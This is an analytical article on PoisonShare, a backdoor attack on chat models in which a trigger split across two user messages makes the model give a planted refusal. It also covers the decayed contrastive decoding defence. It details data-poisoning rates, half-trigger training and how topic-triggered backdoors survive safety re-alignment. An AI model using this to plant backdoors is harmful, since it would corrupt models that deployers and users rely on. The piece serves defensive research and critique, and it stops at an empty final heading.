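# Muhao Chen and colleagues on backdoor triggers spread across the turns of a conversation

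## Backdoors in chat models, and the paper from Muhao Chen's group

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. Much of the early research on backdoors studied programs that assign one label to one piece of text, such as whether a film review is positive. Chat models give an attacker more places to hide a trigger, because a conversation runs over several messages and the model reads all of them. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to misbehave only after two separate triggers had appeared in different user messages. They named the attack PoisonShare and proposed a defence, decayed contrastive decoding (DCD), that acts while the model writes its answer. The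 senior author is Muhao Chen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis.

### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. To generate longer text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely.

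A model trained like this on web pages is good at continuing documents, but it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it again, more briefly, on example conversations. Special markers in these conversations show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Meta-Llama-3-8B, on an open collection of conversations called UltraChat-200k. On four graphics cards, the training took four hours for the first model and eight for the second. This is little enough computation that a small company can fine-tune its own chat model, probably on conversations that somebody else wrote.

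Write $u_1, u_2$ for the user's first two messages and $a_1, a_2$ for the assistant's replies. A turn is one user message together with the reply to it. The probability of the second reply is then

$$P(a_2 \mid u_1, a_1, u_2) = \prod_i P(a_{2,i} \mid u_1, a_1, u_2, a_{2,<i}),$$

where $a_{2,i}$ is the $i$-th token of that reply and $a_{2,<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Everything said so far is on the right of the bar. The weights don't change between messages, so the software hands the model the transcript again each time the user writes. This is why a user can type "make it shorter" and get a sensible result. It is also why an odd word in the first message can still affect the reply to the second.

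### Poisoned data and three measurements

An attacker can install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means planting altered examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, the group's survey of the field (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this with film reviews. The attacker inserts a short, meaningless string into some of the reviews and labels those reviews negative, whatever the reviewer thought. A model fine-tuned on the mixture then classifies any review containing the string as negative, even an enthusiastic one.

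A set of talk slides by Chen, in *On the Mitigation of Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, puts the same thing formally. The training set $D$ consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of input and output. In a small subset $D^*$ every input contains a trigger feature $a^*$ and every output is the attacker's choice $y^*$. The attack works when

$$P(y^* \mid a^*) \gg \mathbb{E}[P(Y \mid X)],$$

that is, when the trigger predicts the attacker's output far more strongly than an ordinary input predicts its output. Chen calls this a prediction shortcut. Spotting one strange word is easier than understanding a review, and neural networks tend to learn the easy thing. Since the trigger is rare in natural text, the shortcut almost never shows up in normal use.

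Liu and colleagues say that a successful backdoor has to be stealthy (the model behaves normally without the trigger) and effective (it reliably misbehaves with it). Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations, and an attacker has put the full trigger and the malicious reply into 50 of them. The poison rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Suppose also that the company's auditors know the trigger and run 200 test conversations that contain it. The model gives the attacker's reply in 190 of them, so the attack success rate (ASR), which measures effectiveness, is 95%. The auditors also run 200 conversations without the trigger, and the model gives the attacker's reply in 4. Clean accuracy, as Tong and colleagues use the term, measures stealth and is 196/200, or 98%. The attacker wants a high ASR and high clean accuracy with a low poison rate.

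Clean accuracy here measures only how often the attacker's reply is absent when the trigger is, so a model that answered every clean question with gibberish would score 100%. To see whether their defence harms the answers, the researchers needed a separate test, MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 grades the replies. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, defines clean accuracy differently, as agreement with GPT-4o-mini's grades. The two papers' figures therefore aren't comparable, even though the first author is the same.

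### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

In PoisonShare's threat model (its assumptions about the attacker's powers and aims), the attacker can add conversations to the fine-tuning data but cannot change the training code. The poisoned conversations might come through crowdsourcing, a company that supplies data, or a forum that the developer scrapes. The developer, or whoever buys the finished model, tests it on clean data, sees nothing wrong and deploys it. The attacker therefore needs a model that passes those tests. A two-part trigger helps because a user who accidentally enters only one part should still get a normal answer.

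*BadJudge* describes three levels of attacker access, which help in judging how strong this assumption is. At the lowest level, the attacker writes text that a crawler may pick up but has no say over its label. At the middle level, a malicious annotator controls both text and label. At the top, the attacker also decides which examples to poison, or uploads poisoned weights for others to download. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, attackers with more access did more damage. The weakest inflated a favoured model's grades by 20%, while the strongest raised them from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The PoisonShare attacker belongs roughly on the middle level, since the attack needs two altered user messages and a chosen reply in the same conversation. Scraped forum threads fit this requirement fairly well, because an attacker can post answers as well as questions.

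The poison rates are harder to defend as realistic. Tong and colleagues tested 5%, 10% and 20%. On the slides, Chen complains that many laboratory tests in the field use an arbitrary rate such as 1% or 5%, and asks researchers to test smaller ones. Chen cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that an attacker could practically poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. The lowest rate in the PoisonShare experiments is 500 times that. The comparison is a bit misleading, though, because the datasets differ so much in size. In a fine-tuning set of 200,000 conversations, 5% is 10,000 conversations, whereas 0.01% of a web collection with 400 million entries is 40,000 entries. A dishonest data supplier could easily poison 10,000 conversations, but a lone crowd worker probably couldn't.

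In the experiments, the malicious reply is a refusal to help with a harmless request. Tong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use the method for bias, disinformation or automated defamation, but they did not test any of these. A refusal is easy to train because the same sentence fits every question and the model only has to learn when to produce it, whereas disinformation has to suit the topic. There is some reason to think the harder version would work. Jun Yan and colleagues, whose experiment Chen summarises on the slides, trained a model to slant its answers slightly against one politician whenever that politician came up. However, that backdoor had an ordinary trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn the same behaviour from a trigger in two parts. Tong and colleagues also concede that their evaluation method could be more robust.

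### The paper and its versions

The paper appears under three titles. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) posted the preprint, *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, on 4 July 2024 and revised it on 28 October. The published version came out in November in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2024, a natural language processing conference held in Miami, with a title ending in "Attacks" instead of "Triggers". Chen's own reference lists have a third wording, with "against" in place of "from". The order of the two middle authors also differs, with Jiashu Xu before Qin Liu in the preprint and after Liu in the published version.

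In the first version, from July, the authors called their defence "self-contrastive decoding". In October they renamed it "decayed contrastive decoding". The tables of results stayed the same, so the new name does not reflect new experiments.

Terry Tong, the first author, held an undergraduate fellowship while working on the paper. Qin Liu is a doctoral candidate whom Chen advises, according to Liu's homepage. Chen is listed last, as group leaders usually are in computer science. According to UC Davis' *Muhao Chen* page, he directs the Language Understanding and Knowledge Acquisition (LUKA) Lab, which he founded at the University of Southern California before moving to Davis in 2023. His share of the paper's funding came from the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and Amazon.

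### Where it fits in Chen's research

The closest predecessor of PoisonShare is *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), which Xu and Chen wrote with three others. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on tasks that each come with a written instruction, such as "Is this review positive?". The attack put the trigger in the instruction and left the examples and their labels unchanged. About 1,000 malicious tokens were enough, out of more than 150,000 by the count on Chen's slides. In one slide's comparison on a hate-speech task, the poisoned instruction reached an attack success rate of 94.5%, against 64.8% for the best of four attacks that altered the examples themselves. Each instruction accompanies many examples, which helps explain why the attack needed so few malicious tokens. PoisonShare instead spreads the trigger across separate user messages in a conversation.

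The lab had also built earlier defences, mostly for models that choose among a few labels. One of them, DPoE, trains a small model alongside the main one. The small model learns the shortcut, the main model learns from what is left, and the developer then discards the small model. An extension of this idea cut the ASR from 90.8% to 29.1% on detecting offensive language, with four kinds of trigger mixed together at a poison rate of 20%. Chat models are harder to defend because they can produce any text, so there is no short list of labels to watch.

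In a September 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues separate defence from detection. A defence is meant to make a backdoor harmless without necessarily finding it, and researchers judge it by ASR and by how well normal behaviour survives. Detection is meant to identify whether a given text or model is poisoned, so researchers judge it by false alarms and misses. DCD is a defence in this sense. The rival methods in the PoisonShare experiments, ONION and BKI, look for suspicious words and remove them.

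The survey closes with four open problems: threats at newer stages of development and use, including conversations over many turns; poison rates as low as those an attacker could achieve on the web; models that outsiders can reach only through an online service; and the variety of things an attacker might want. PoisonShare addresses the first. It makes little progress on the others, because it uses poison rates of 5% and up, a defence that needs access to the model's inner layers, and a single malicious reply. For triggers spread over several turns, the survey cites Yunzhuo Hao, Wenkai Yang and Yankai Lin, whose work Tong and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own.

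In *Research Statement*, written for a tenure review, Chen (2025) divides the lab's security work into threats during training, threats during use, and privacy. PoisonShare appears under the first heading, as an attack on "conversational tuning". Chen also lists the paper among defences at the stage of data preparation, which is strange because DCD leaves the data unchanged and changes how the model picks its words. Backdoors can also steer newer systems called agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) found that defences made specifically for agents were still comparatively scarce.

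In the Cognitive Computation Group's *Interview with Muhao Chen (CCG 2019-2020)* (2025), Chen said that safety matters now because language models are becoming the backbone of more and more systems. He was modest about his own role in UC Davis' *New Assistant Professor Aims to Make AI Safe and Secure*: "our part is just a small part of the very large picture." He explains his motivation most fully on the Future of Life Institute's *Muhao Chen* page. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asks why he cares about existential safety, and he replies that his research is about "making advanced AI trustworthy under real-world incentives and adversarial pressure". He argues that today's jailbreaks and data leaks could grow much worse as models become more capable and act more on their own, and that in hospitals or critical infrastructure "small alignment or security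 gaps can cascade into large, systemic harms".

These are Chen's views, and his three co-authors did not sign them. His examples in that answer are guardrails for agents and automated searches for dangerous behaviour, and he doesn't mention backdoors. The joint paper has a narrower subject, harm to the people who use a poisoned chat model, and its evidence comes from two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

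## How a backdoor is split between two user messages

Tong and colleagues took the idea for PoisonShare from cryptography. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among $n$ people so that any $k$ of them can recover it together, while $k-1$ of them learn nothing about it. For $k=2$ the scheme needs only a straight line. Pick a random number $r$, write the secret $s$ into

$$f(x) = s + r x,$$

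and give the first person $f(1)$, the second $f(2)$ and so on. If the secret is 7 and the random number is 3, the first person gets 10 and the second gets 13. Together they can compute $2 \times 10 - 13 = 7$. Alone, the first person knows only that $s + r = 10$, which is compatible with any secret. (The real scheme works with remainders after division by a prime number, so that no secret is likelier than another.)

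In PoisonShare, the malicious reply corresponds to the secret, and the parts of the distributed trigger, which stand in different user messages, correspond to the shares. With two parts $t_1$ and $t_2$, a poisoned training conversation has the form

$$(u_1 + t_1,\; a_1),\quad (u_2 + t_2,\; a_{\text{adv}}).$$

The plus sign means the attacker adds the trigger text to the user's message. The attacker leaves the first reply unchanged and replaces the second with their own, $a_{\text{adv}}$.

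The analogy is fairly loose. Shamir's shares together contain the secret, whereas the malicious reply is stored in the model's weights and the trigger parts only release it. Shamir's guarantee is also a theorem, while a model at best tends to ignore one part on its own, and training may fail to produce that tendency. Every trigger in the experiments has two parts and needs both, so the experiments don't use the freedom to choose $k$ and $n$. The abstract mentions results "with 3 triggers", but these are three kinds of two-part trigger, not one trigger in three parts. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a model would learn to give the malicious reply only after three parts, or after any two out of three.

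### Teaching the model to ignore half a trigger

A half trigger is one of the two parts alone, and it should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Training on clean and fully poisoned conversations doesn't guarantee this. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first part is present and 0 if it isn't, define $x_2$ in the same way for the second part, and imagine a very simple model that gives the malicious reply whenever

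$$b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0.$$

The model behaves normally on clean conversations if $b < 0$ and misbehaves on conversations with both parts if $b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. The values $b=-1$, $w_1=2$, $w_2=0$ meet both conditions, so a model with these values fits its training data perfectly. But the first part alone makes it misbehave, and the second part has no effect.

The remedy is to add conversations that contain half of the trigger and keep their normal reply. In the simple model, these add two conditions, $b + w_1 < 0$ and $b + w_2 < 0$, so neither part alone can activate the backdoor. The values $b=-3$, $w_1=w_2=2$ now work, since one part gives a score of −1 and both together give +1. A language model is much more complicated than this, but the gap in the training data is the same.

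Two other studies suggest that the gap matters in practice. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of two to three billion parameters to mislabel any text containing a certain two-word name, without adding half-trigger examples. In one of these models, the full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time, either word alone 41% to 43% of the time, and an unrelated name about 20% of the time. Half the trigger therefore produced the wrong label roughly twice as often as an unrelated name.

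Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had already used the remedy on triggers split between two fields of a single prompt, the instruction and the text it applies to. In one emotion-recognition experiment, they fully poisoned 3% of the data and varied the number of half-trigger examples. When each type of half-trigger example was as common as the fully poisoned ones, the instruction part alone set off the backdoor 3.44% of the time. With half as many, it did so 35.11% of the time. But adding more half-trigger examples can slightly lower the full trigger's success rate.

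More parts would make this harder, because the model should ignore every incomplete combination of them. Huang and colleagues point out that a trigger with $n$ parts has $2^n - 2$ such combinations, which is two for a two-part trigger, six for three parts and 14 for four.

The half-trigger conversations also make the attack larger than the poison rate suggests, because the rate counts only conversations with the full trigger and the malicious reply. Tong and colleagues alter a further portion of the data "corresponding to the poison rate" to hold half triggers, but they don't make clear whether the two halves share this portion or get one each. A poison rate of 5% therefore means that the attacker has altered 10% or 15% of the conversations, and a rate of 20% means 40% or 60%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) also leave matched harmless examples out of the rate in *The Model Plants the Trigger*.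 A reviewer has less reason to reject half-trigger conversations, since their replies contain nothing malicious, but the attacker still has to get them into the dataset.

### Two models and three kinds of trigger

The researchers fine-tuned both models, Mistral and Llama, on half of UltraChat-200k, or roughly 100,000 conversations. At poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 of these contained the full trigger. The trigger's parts were always in the first two user messages, and the malicious reply was always the assistant's second.

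Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger. The first was rare tokens, short letter strings that hardly ever occur in ordinary writing. The second was speaker names placed before the user's message, as in dialogues copied from web forums. The third was strings found by a program that searches for text with a strong effect on the model.

The malicious reply was a fixed sentence: "As a helpful assistant chatbot, I am unable to answer that question." The researchers used a smaller language model, RoBERTa-large, to turn this sentence and the actual reply into lists of numbers. They counted an attack as successful if the lists' cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction, exceeded 0.65. They chose this threshold to include reworded refusals but exclude unrelated answers. They report no comparison with human judgements, so it's hard to say how often the method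 errs. They used the same test for clean accuracy and for half triggers.

The two "half" figures in the table are the percentages of conversations in which the first part of the trigger alone and the second part alone produced the refusal. The attacker wants these figures low and the others high.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: half | Mistral: clean | Llama: ASR | Llama: half | Llama: clean |
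| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare tokens | 5% | 99.05 | 3.03 / 0.87 | 100.0 | 74.98 | 38.32 / 37.75 | 64.47 |
| Rare tokens | 10% | 96.36 | 5.19 / 0.95 | 99.74 | 89.00 | 30.62 / 59.83 | 86.33 |
| Rare tokens | 20% | 99.22 | 0.95 / 0.17 | 99.78 | 99.74 | 16.70 / 8.23 | 96.15 |
| Names | 5% | 97.58 | 10.99 / 0.78 | 99.96 | 62.86 | 11.85 / 36.62 | 91.61 |
| Names | 10% | 95.67 | 1.64 / 5.28 | 99.74 | 72.21 | 28.89 / 13.51 | 93.25 |
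| Names | 20% | 85.11 | 9.52 / 1.21 | 99.91 | 89.70 | 42.13 / 9.44 | 93.38 |
| Machine-searched | 5% | 93.94 | 0.0 / 0.87 | 100.0 | 64.76 | 44.03 / 3.64 | 99.96 |
| Machine-searched | 10% | 99.65 | 1.38 / 0.43 | 100.0 | 85.19 | 0.42 / 2.51 | 99.05 |
| Machine-searched | 20% | 79.48 | 1.47 / 3.55 | 100.0 | 83.20 | 9.18 / 21.45 | 98.40 |

On Mistral the attack works as intended. With rare tokens and a 5% poison rate, the full trigger sets off the refusal 99.05% of the time, its parts alone almost never do, and clean conversations never do. Tong and colleagues write that half triggers fire in under 10% of cases in every Mistral setting, though their results show a minor exception at the 5% poison rate, where the first name alone fires in 10.99% of cases.

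On Llama, the attack succeeds 74.98% of the time with the same rare tokens at the same 5%, but the model also refuses about 38% of the time when it sees only half the trigger. Its clean accuracy is 64.47%, so it refuses more than a third of conversations that contain no trigger at all. One part of the trigger therefore adds only two or three percentage points to the refusal rate, while the full trigger roughly doubles it. This backdoor is not selective, and anyone who used the model for a few minutes would notice the unwarranted refusals.

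The rare-token backdoor on Llama becomes reasonably clean only at a 20% poison rate, where the altered conversations make up at least 40% of the training data. The backdoor that uses names never does. At 20%, the first name alone still causes a refusal 42.13% of the time, and at every poison rate the model refuses 6% to 8% of clean conversations. Machine-searched strings at 10% give Llama's best combination, with an ASR of 85.19% and very few false alarms. The abstract's claim that altering 5% of the data can give an ASR above 99% holds for one of the six combinations of model and trigger at that rate. The claim also leaves out the half-trigger conversations.

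The researchers suggest that Mistral learned the backdoor more readily than Llama because smaller models learn shortcuts more easily. Huang and colleagues' results for one family of models give this some support. A stable backdoor required 3% poisoned data in the model with 7 billion parameters, at least 5% in the 13-billion version and 10% in the 30-billion version. But those models differ in size by factors of two to four, whereas Llama is only about a seventh larger than Mistral. Different companies also trained Llama and Mistral on different data, so size is probably a small part of the explanation.

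### More poison sometimes gives a weaker attack

On Mistral, the attack success rate for names falls from 97.58% to 95.67% and then to 85.11% as the poison rate increases. For machine-searched strings, it rises from 93.94% to 99.65% and then drops to 79.48%.

Tong and colleagues suggest that a large amount of poison may confuse the model, or that the growing number of half-trigger conversations may make it less sensitive to the full trigger. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the number of half-trigger conversations rises with the poison rate. The second explanation fits what Huang and colleagues saw when they changed only the proportion of half-trigger examples. They also saw a similar drop in one model, whose ASR fell from 94.47% to 76.70% as the poisoned share rose from 3% to 5%. They too suspected that the model had overlearned the examples that train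 it to do nothing.

The PoisonShare results include only one figure per setting, with no indication of how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The fall of more than 12 points for names is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table may well be.

### Does it matter where the parts stand?

The abstract also states that what the model learns is "invariant to the position of the trigger utterance". To check this, the researchers tested the poisoned Mistral models, but not Llama, on conversations with the trigger rearranged. They swapped the two parts, moved the second part from the second user message to the third, or put the first part in both messages and left out the second part. In the last case, a model that had learned the right combination should answer normally. The figures are the percentage of conversations in which the model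 gave the malicious reply.

| Trigger | Poison rate | As trained | Swapped | Second part one turn later | First part twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare tokens | 5% | 99.05 | 69.78 | 67.88 | 18.87 |
| Rare tokens | 10% | 96.36 | 85.45 | 64.94 | 20.95 |
| Rare tokens | 20% | 99.22 | 82.77 | 66.58 | 73.77 |
| Names | 5% | 97.58 | 98.44 | 54.37 | 0.17 |
| Names | 10% | 95.67 | 96.88 | 60.26 | 0.26 |
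| Names | 20% | 85.11 | 86.06 | 50.91 | 0.09 |
| Machine-searched | 5% | 93.94 | 93.59 | 75.58 | 75.58 |
| Machine-searched | 10% | 99.65 | 99.57 | 11.77 | 73.94 |
| Machine-searched | 20% | 79.48 | 79.22 | 29.61 | 5.89 |

Swapping the parts makes almost no difference for names and machine-searched strings. For rare tokens, it lowers the attack's success rate by 11 to 29 points, but the attack still mostly works. So the order of the parts matters little, though this finding is narrower than the one in the abstract because the trigger text is still in the first two user messages after a swap.

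Delaying the second part by one turn does change its position, and the ASR drops to between 11.77% and 75.58%. In the worst case for the attacker, machine-searched strings at 10%, it falls by 88 points. Tong and colleagues say the rate degrades "somewhat as the model begins to forget past context", which understates the drop. Their explanation is also doubtful, since the software gives the model the whole transcript at every turn and these conversations are short. An alternative explanation is that the model learned a rule that partly depends on the two parts being in neighbouring messages, because it never saw a poisoned conversation with an ordinary exchange between them. The paper has no experiment that would decide between the two explanations.

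When the same name appears in both messages, the model almost never refuses, so it has learned to look for two particular names. When the same nonsense string appears in both, the model often refuses, in up to three quarters of conversations. (One row gives the figure 75.58% twice, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) A likely reason is that the half-trigger conversations contained only one altered message each, so a rule such as "refuse if there is gibberish in both messages" fits the training data as well as the rule the attacker intended. For some triggers, then, the backdoor is less selective than the low half-trigger figures suggest.

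Huang and colleagues had a similar problem. Their backdoor fired when both parts of the trigger were in the same field of the prompt, although no training example had put them together there. They had to add more examples in which the parts were in the wrong places and the answer was normal. Models can learn to depend on position when the training data require it, as in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), where the turn number is the trigger.

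Other work gives mixed evidence on whether triggers work at a distance. Bocheng Chen (not Muhao Chen), Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, poisoned chatbots with only 125 to 350 million parameters. They repeated one trigger in every user message instead of splitting it into required parts, and reached an ASR of at least 96% with 2% of the data poisoned. When the training conversations had triggers only near the start, five or seven sentences before the malicious line, the attack still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, so a model can evidently learn a connection over that distance. But the test conversations had a trigger in every message, so this result does not show that a distant trigger is enough to activate the trained backdoor.

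Sivapiromrat and colleagues separated the two words of their trigger within a single text. With 20 tokens between the words, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 44%, about the same as with one word alone. Models that had learned several similar triggers stayed at 86%, but the first word alone worked 71% of the time in those models, so the attack didn't really depend on the second.

### Topics as triggers

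*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Yang, Hao and Lin, 2025), a concurrent study that Tong and colleagues cite, uses the topics of the user's questions as triggers. A filter can look for strange strings, and perhaps for names at the start of a message, but it would have much more trouble detecting these topics. In one version, the user asks a harmful question about robbery and later one about drugs. The model refuses the first and answers the second. In the other version, the first topic is banking, which is harmless, and the second is robbery. The malicious behaviour is the opposite of PoisonShare's, because the model helps when it should refuse.

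The training data again included conversations with only one harmful topic and a safe reply, which serve as half-trigger conversations. About 8% of the data carried the full trigger. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model handled the first question properly and gave a harmful answer to the second, as judged by GPT-4. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with two harmful topics and 93% with one. The rates were 89% and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 76% and 86% on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Without poisoned training data, the same models had rates between 3% and 18%. The poisoned models still refused 88% to 96% of the time when a harmful question on one of the trigger topics was asked alone, so a routine safety check would probably miss the backdoor.

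Tong and colleagues say that their attack, PoisonShare, differs from the topic backdoor because it stays hidden until all triggers have appeared. That is hard to accept, since the refusal rates show that the topic backdoor does the same. The differences are that PoisonShare uses inserted text, and that Tong and colleagues compare three kinds of it and test defences.

The most worrying result is that the backdoor can survive if a company downloads the chat model and fine-tunes it again on helpful and safe conversations, which Yang and colleagues call re-alignment. After they did this with 20,000 fresh conversations, the backdoor still worked 60% to 72% of the time across the three models. The success rate of a backdoor with robbery as its only trigger, tested on the smallest model, fell from 78% to 10%. This makes sense because ordinary safety data contain plenty of refusals to questions about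 robbery, which directly contradict the single-topic backdoor. They are much less likely to contain a conversation that contradicts the two-topic backdoor by going from one trigger topic to the other and ending in a refusal.

Further tests on the smallest model support this. The attack success rate stayed above 50% with re-alignment sets of up to 40,000 conversations, and it was 59% and 55% when the re-alignment data came from a different source than the poisoned data. Each figure is based on 100 test conversations, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 10% and 65% is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

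Chen and colleagues did not test whether the PoisonShare backdoor survives further training. The same reasoning should apply, because a clean dataset will almost never contain both parts of the trigger in one conversation. If so, a developer who suspects a model has this backdoor can't rely on more fine-tuning with ordinary data to remove it. One alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is writing.

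## How decayed contrastive decoding works

Decayed contrastive decoding (DCD) changes the probabilities from which software picks each token of the reply. Tong and colleagues built it from two earlier methods unrelated to security. Contrastive decoding aims to make text less repetitive, and DoLa aims to reduce factual errors.

### Contrastive decoding and DoLa

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, set a large language model, the expert, against a small one, the amateur. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more often than large ones, so it makes sense to avoid tokens that the amateur likes too much. Each possible next token $x$ gets the score

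$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x),$$

and the software looks for text with high scores. In one example, the expert gives a correct year, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and leans towards repeating words such as "Hawaii". After the subtraction, "1961" comes out ahead of "Hawaii".

However, subtraction alone can give a meaningless token the highest score. In the same example, the expert gives "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the token scores highest because the amateur's probability for it is tens of thousands of times lower still. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most likely token. They also advise choosing an amateur that shows the behaviour one wants to remove, and this choice matters a lot for DCD.

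DoLa needs only one model. A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, 32 of them in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each layer revises the lists of numbers that represent the text so far. After the last layer, a large matrix called the output projection turns the numbers into a score $z_x$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_x = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

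Software can also apply the output projection to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier layer as the amateur and the last layer as the expert, in order to amplify what the late layers add. In the paper's example, the wrong answer, "Seattle", has a similar probability in all layers, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. Subtracting the earlier layer's prediction therefore favours "Olympia".

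### One token, step by step

DCD uses almost the same procedure to suppress a backdoor. For each token of the reply, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model on the conversation and the reply so far, and applies the output projection to each of the last eight layers. Layer $j$ then has its own next-token distribution $q_j$, and the last layer has $q_N$.
2. It chooses the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from $q_N$.
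3. It subtracts $\log q_M$ from $\log q_N$ for every token.
4. It rules out tokens that fall below a threshold.
5. It weakens the correction by a factor $E(t)$ that shrinks with the token's position $t$ in the reply, and then picks a token.

The measure of difference in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $R = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}.$$

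The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two layers' token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\log 2$ when they have no token in common. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change it, so it measures how far apart the distributions are but not which layer gives the malicious reply a higher probability.

The decay in step 5 is the main addition to DoLa. In preliminary experiments, Tong and colleagues found that subtracting at full strength throughout the reply suppressed the backdoor but made ordinary answers worse. They therefore made the correction strong at the start and let it fade quickly. The idea came from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), whose paper *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared chat models with the base models underneath them. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model chose the token that the base model ranked most likely. The differences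 were largest in the first few tokens, and words such as "sorry" and "cannot" were among those that changed most. Given a suitable opening, such as "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could continue with a fluent answer.

A correction that fades as the reply goes on suits a backdoor whose malicious reply is a fixed refusal. If the software can keep the model from starting with "As a helpful assistant chatbot", the model will probably continue whatever answer it has begun, because the words it has already written become part of its context. But if a malicious reply began normally and became harmful in its third sentence, the correction would have faded long before then.

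### When subtraction makes the refusal more likely

In this invented example, a conversation contains the full trigger, and only two tokens can open the reply. One leads to the refusal and has a last-layer probability of 0.60, while the other leads to a helpful answer and has a probability of 0.40. The table shows two possible earlier layers and the result of subtracting each, ignoring the threshold and the decay for now.

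| Layer | Refusal | Helpful | JSD from last layer | Refusal after subtraction | Helpful after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – | – |
| Layer 30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Layer 26 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Subtracting log probabilities is the same as dividing the probabilities. With layer 30, the refusal gets $0.60/0.75 = 0.8$ and the helpful opener gets $0.40/0.25 = 1.6$, so the helpful opener ends up with a probability of $1.6/2.4 = 0.67$. With layer 26, the refusal gets 3 and the helpful opener gets 0.5, so the refusal's probability rises to $3/3.5 = 0.86$ and the defence makes the backdoor stronger.

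For a refusal token $r$ and a helpful token $h$, the odds after subtraction are

$$\frac{\hat p(r)}{\hat p(h)} = \frac{q_N(r)}{q_N(h)} \cdot \frac{q_M(h)}{q_M(r)}.$$

So subtraction makes the refusal less likely only if the earlier layer already gives it a higher probability than the helpful opener. For the helpful opener to become more likely than the refusal, the earlier layer has to favor the refusal more strongly than the last layer does. If a well-trained backdoor gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 in the last layer, the earlier layer has to give it more than 0.99.

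The rule for choosing the layer makes this worse. It selects the layer that differs most from the last one, which in the example is layer 26, the harmful choice.

Chang, Peng and colleagues prove in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that contrastive decoding can be seen as extrapolating the change from a small model to a large one towards a hypothetical, much larger model. DCD likewise extrapolates the change from layer $M$ to the last layer. If the last few layers move towards the refusal, DCD moves further in the same direction. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the same arithmetic, subtracting a model's pre-trained version from its post-trained version to isolate what the later training added, which in a backdoored model would include the backdoor.

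Tong and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the earlier layer. They conjecture that it "neutralizes the poisonous effects of the final output", which suggests a layer free of the poison, like layer 26. They later warn that the defence may be incomplete if the layer is too shallow and "has not yet generated the backdoor output". The warning is consistent with the arithmetic. The conjecture would be a good reason to use the earlier layer's prediction directly, or to add it instead of subtracting it. Adding $\log q_{26}$ in the example would bring the refusal down to 0.27.

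### Which layers contain the backdoor?

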